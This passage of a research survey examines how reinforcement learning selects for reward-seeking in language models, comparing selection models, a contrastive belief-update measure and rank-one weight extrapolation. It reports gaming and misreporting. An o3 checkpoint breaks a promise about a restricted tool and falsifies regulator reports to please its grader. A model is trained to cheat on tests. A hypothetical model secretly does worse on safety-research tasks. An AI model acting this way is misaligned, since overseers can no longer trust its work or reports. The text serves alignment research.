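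Another commenter points out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. The argument from variety therefore applies to general strategies of every kind, including the ones developers want. Similarly, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours about equally, so predicting that some motive in the family will spread does not identify which one.

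In *Physics of RL*, each environment adds its own training, so more varied runs are also longer. A simple count suggests that variety could favour general strategies even if the amount of computation stayed fixed. If 10,000 attempts are divided evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practised in up to 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

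In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, so that researchers can test competing explanations against each other. The team reports that the framework held up across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

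### Measuring reward-seeking during one run

Testing any of these models requires measuring reward-seeking, which is difficult because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model usually do the same things. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, since models often recognize this as a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that described what the grader rewards. They then observed whether its behaviour changed to match.

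Their first attempts failed for an instructive reason. A model that had learned that one party liked a certain coding style tended to infer that other parties liked it too, so a change in style did not reveal whom the model was trying to please. They therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader G prefers a feature f and a rival authority D prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy's work shows the feature, the measure is

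logit R(G prefers f, D opposes it) − logit R(G opposes f, D prefers it),

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained only its capabilities, before any safety training. They used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though by different amounts in different evaluations. When two other authorities were compared, the gap between them stayed comparatively flat. Reinforcement learning had therefore mainly made the model more responsive to the grader rather than to authorities in general.

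In a second test, with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing, leadership to want honesty | Grader said to reward honesty, leadership to want finishing | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
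| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in another evaluation, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

They also checked the method on models whose motives they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, which Redwood thought had learned the habit less deeply, shifted much less.

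These are good reasons to trust the measure, at least for coding. The rise during training fits the selection models, but it does not test their predictions about variety, because every checkpoint came from one run with one set of environments. Testing those predictions would require training several models with the same amount of compute on different numbers of environments and applying the measure to each. The measure also records how strongly behaviour responds to a belief, not the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, so it cannot show directly whether that share follows the replicator equation, the gradient equation or neither.

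### Forecasting the score alone

Another regularity in reinforcement learning allows accurate forecasts of a single run without reference to traits. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), Yuchen and colleagues compared weights before and after training. The change in a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and they found that its largest rank-one component was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-one change responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, describing a rank-one change takes about 8,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million for an arbitrary change.

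This component also grew roughly linearly during training, so engineers can stop early and extrapolate. If they stop after 40% of the steps, they would multiply the change so far by 2.5. Yuchen and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.5 times while retaining more than 96% of the reasoning performance. They later extended the tests from 8 models and 7 training algorithms to 13 models and 10 algorithms.

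Like a scaling law, this extrapolation forecasts performance, but it applies to one run and needs the beginning of that run as input. It does not show what the model learned. In Geodesic's example, runs with the same success rate at every step produced models with different motives, and a forecast of the success rate would have been right for all of them. Researchers might still be able to study traits by applying a test such as Højmark and colleagues' to the extrapolated weights before the run finishes. That would work only if traits can be extrapolated as well as scores can, which the results on reasoning do not establish.

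### A trait without a known cause

A hypothetical case shows how far the selection models could help explain a trait that nobody had predicted. Suppose a model does worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and does not disclose the difference. Suppose also that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and that the developers cannot find the exact cause.

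The selection models would narrow the possibilities a little. If training had included many such tasks and graded them correctly, worse work would have earned less reward and the trait should have become rarer. If the trait became more common instead, that would suggest that training had seldom penalized it, or that it had spread along with something else that did earn reward. Telling these apart would require knowing which traits were present at earlier checkpoints, how much reward each one earned and how changes in one affected the others.

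### What a forecast would require

Each approach could predict a given model's traits, or in the last case its scores, if researchers knew certain quantities beforehand.

| Approach | What researchers would have to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | The trait's starting share and its reward advantage | The advantage changes as skills improve |
| Geodesic | The starting share of each motive, and how each one behaves in and out of training | Motives that behave alike in training are hard to tell apart |
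| *Physics of RL* | Also how fast each skill improves and how well it transfers | 1,000 environments form almost 500,000 pairs |
| Apollo Research | The training pressures on each trait | Estimating them before the run, or from smaller runs |
| Rank-one extrapolation | The weights early in the same run | It forecasts scores and not traits |

Even the starting share is hard to measure for a rare trait. If one attempt in 1,000 shows the trait, a sample of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none, and estimating the share to within about 10% takes around 100,000 attempts. Under the gradient equation, the time a rare trait needs is inversely proportional to its starting share, so an estimate of half the true share doubles the predicted time.

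*Physics of RL* recommends starting with small experiments and describes existing large runs as far too complicated for this purpose. It proposes fine-tuning language models so that reward-seeking has a known advantage, training them on one environment at a time, and checking whether the share of reward-seeking rises along the predicted S-shaped curve. Researchers could then train on several environments at once and check whether reward-seeking wins from a lower starting share, as the model implies.

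Telling motives apart is harder. Developers already try to change a model's motives, but they have no reliable way to check the result. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers who expect a model to cheat during training tell it that cheating is allowed. They hope training will then reinforce following instructions instead of seeking reward. Puria points out that it might still strengthen reward-seeking and only tie it to the kind of environment in which the prompt appears. Both outcomes could produce the same behaviour during training, and Puria thinks researchers cannot yet predict which one they will get.
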